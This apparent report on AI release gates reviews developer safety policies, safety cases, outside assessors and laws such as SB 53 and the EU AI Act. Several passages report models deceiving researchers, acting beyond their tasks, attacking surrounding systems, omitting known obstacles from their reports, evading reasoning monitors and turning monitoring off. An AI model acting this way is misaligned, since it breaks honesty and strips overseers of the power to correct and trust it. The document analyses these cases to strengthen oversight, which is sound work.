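According to the same post, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers had a long queue of flags, some of them wrong, and dismissed a few real ones without any executive having lowered the bar. The mail agent's team would also be tempted to dismiss real alarms if its summary judge raised six false ones a night. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and a deployer could go further by having a second person check a sample of the dismissals.

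### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

The withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the case closest to an ordinary agent's release gate, because it failed for overstepping its tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, the criteria given by Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, were keeping to the boundaries of the task, getting authorisation for actions, and communicating with the user.

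Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. It had tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, using a trap built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The next version of Astra then missed the bar, so a good result on overstepping evidently doesn't carry over to a successor, even one from the same family.

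GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), and OpenAI adjusted how it refuses high-risk requests.

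Omitting known obstacles is a failure to communicate with the user, which was one of GPT-6.1 Astra's three failings. The new model may communicate far better than the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Or OpenAI may have accepted a level of performance in November that it had rejected in September. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI has published neither GPT-6.1 Astra's results nor a pass mark.

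Withholding a model also keeps outsiders from examining the evidence. When Anthropic held back a model with strong security skills, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that this served the company's image while preventing experts from checking its claims. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that Anthropic hadn't allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. Her objection is fair, but Anthropic also announced that its new flagship model deceives the company's own staff, which a company inventing dangers to impress people would be unlikely to do.

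Some of the pressure on a bar comes from competitors' products and prices. In late October, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra to all paying ChatGPT users at half the earlier Terra's API price. It was also a Critical model, and OpenAI suggested using it to read incoming invoices and enter them into accounting software. In August, the possibility of a Critical rating had stopped work across the company. By October, OpenAI could reuse safeguards from Astra, which is a good reason to move faster. An outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI moved faster for that reason or because it had become used to the rating.

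### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Early safety policies promised more than later ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of the early policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections were insufficient. Anthropic's promise was the best known because it guaranteed adequate safeguards in advance.

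In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays reporting by TIME, describes three commitments that replaced the old version: to be more transparent about risks, to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if Anthropic both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

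Anthropic's reason is that it can't sensibly commit unilaterally while its competitors press ahead, because if the most careful developer stops, the others will keep going and it will have less influence over how the technology turns out. OpenAI made a similar argument on 1 December, when it called for limits that all developers would share because a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It left open where the first limit should be and how a developer would pass it.

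The argument is strong when applied to the race to build more capable models, but the new condition is a very weak bar. If three developers are nearly level and all adopt Anthropic's wording, each can honestly believe that another is ahead, so none has to stop, however large the risk. The condition also depends on two judgements that only the company makes.

After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still froze changes to its training environments in the spring and paused the riskier ones in the summer, so it didn't become less cautious straight away. It now publishes some of its goals in advance in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and in August it called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down. Relying on a promise is still risky, because a customer who had chosen Anthropic for its guarantee would have lost it in February without having any say.

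The competitive argument is much less convincing for a company that only deploys agents, because releasing a mail agent a month early doesn't give it a lasting advantage in shaping humanity's future. Waiting might mean a lost sale or an awkward meeting with a customer, which the company can weigh against the damage from a leak.

### Safety cases and the power to say no

OpenAI's main answer to doubts about its own judgement is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In its 28 September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called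 full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case for the mail agent might start from the claim that no private data leaves the company through the agent without the user's approval. Two further claims support it, that the mail server holds messages to new addresses and that the network gateway refuses web addresses the agent has written itself. Evidence such as the permission checks and the replayed attacks supports each claim. The case must also state its assumptions, for instance that the inventory lists every program that opens links. This gives it an advantage over an attack success rate alone, because a reader can see which assumption would invalidate the argument if it were false.

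The drawback is that somebody has to judge the argument, and the people who wrote it want to proceed. OpenAI's guidelines try to deal with this. The procedure is set out by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. A person from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
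3. Senior leaders review both. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run than requiring a majority vote. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of stopping a bad run, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. But they work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same deadline, so the true figure is probably closer to 30%. The automatic pause avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on anyone being willing to order it.

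The pause needs working monitors. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the idea from training to release. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before outsiders get access. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so the company could skip that step. Deployers have little published guidance on writing their own safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, does not cover companies that build products on other developers' models.

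### What outside assessors can see

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company signed up four organisations for a first round.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
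| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

They get much more access than an ordinary outside tester. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems among the material available, depending on the assessment. Earlier outside testing usually meant attacking a nearly finished model for a limited time. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* records that the company has long used testers such as METR and the British and American government institutes. Such tests can reveal a weakness, but they can't show whether the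 developer ignored its own results.

Critics say the new access still falls well short of the promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

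In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms that limit what Apollo can publish about OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

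Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI said it fired them over information-sharing in an outside collaboration. They may have a grievance, but they also know better than most people what an investigator needs. Whether or not the firings were justified, they might well make other employees hesitate to talk to an assessor.

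The biggest gap for release bars, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could find the alignment tests excellent without learning whether anybody delayed a launch because of them. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a second study that would include how test results inform release decisions.

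OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. thezvi thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord, but not the stronger pledge Altman made on 12 September.

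### What the law can compel

California's SB 53 makes a company's own bar legally binding. A large frontier developer, which the law defines by computing power and annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the company still sets the bar, and it can lower it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would stop a quiet waiver four days before a launch, but not a public change of policy like Anthropic's.

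The EU has stronger powers over the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the clearest power among the checks discussed here for an outsider to take a model off the market. However, the Commission would normally use it after release, and the extra duties on systemic risk cover only the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under these EU duties and SB 53, and applies to some internal uses as well as released products.

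Older laws reach further. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, adds that he also wants better monitoring, secure test environments and $2,500 per violation.

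These are allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. California sued four months after the breach, too late to prevent it, but a ruling in the state's favor could change how other companies weigh their next launch.

The suit also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive, which is relevant to ordinary deployers. A company that advertises "we never release an agent with a known leak" and then approves an exception may have misled its customers. Unfortunately, this risk may lead lawyers to advise companies to promise as little as possible. A precise promise that states its exceptions, like the mail agent's gate, is safer than a slogan and more useful to the buyer.

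### Which checks reach an ordinary deployer

Most of these checks were designed for a handful of companies.

| Check | Whom it covers | Can it stop a release? | The mail agent's company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Developers that agree to them | No, but they can publish | No |
| White House accord | The six signatories | Not legally | No |
| SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Only by enforcing the developer's own framework | No |
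| EU powers over general-purpose models | Makers of the models | Yes, mostly after release | No, unless it substantially modifies a model |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Businesses in the state | A court can order changes, usually after harm | Yes, if it does business there |
| Private certification | Companies that apply | Only if buyers insist on it | Yes, by choice |

The best-known certificate made for agents is AIUC-1, a standard introduced in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents. An auditor examines the applicant's controls, and testers attack the agent and repeat the tests at least every three months. The applicant pays for this work, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Insurance creates the opposite incentive, because an insurer that covers weak agents has to pay for their leaks. Like any passed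 test, a certificate applies only to what was tested, so a buyer should ask which version, tools and permissions the testers examined, and what happens when the provider updates the model.

The mail agent's company can get much of the benefit without a certificate. It can have the pipeline automatically report each failed gate to a board member who has no stake in the launch, so that no manager has to decide whether to report it. It can give an outside tester the right to see every signed exception and every dismissed flag. It can also promise in customers' contracts to tell them about any exception before they receive the version it covers. The chief executive could then still show the new version in four days, but would have to tell the customer about the leaked document first.
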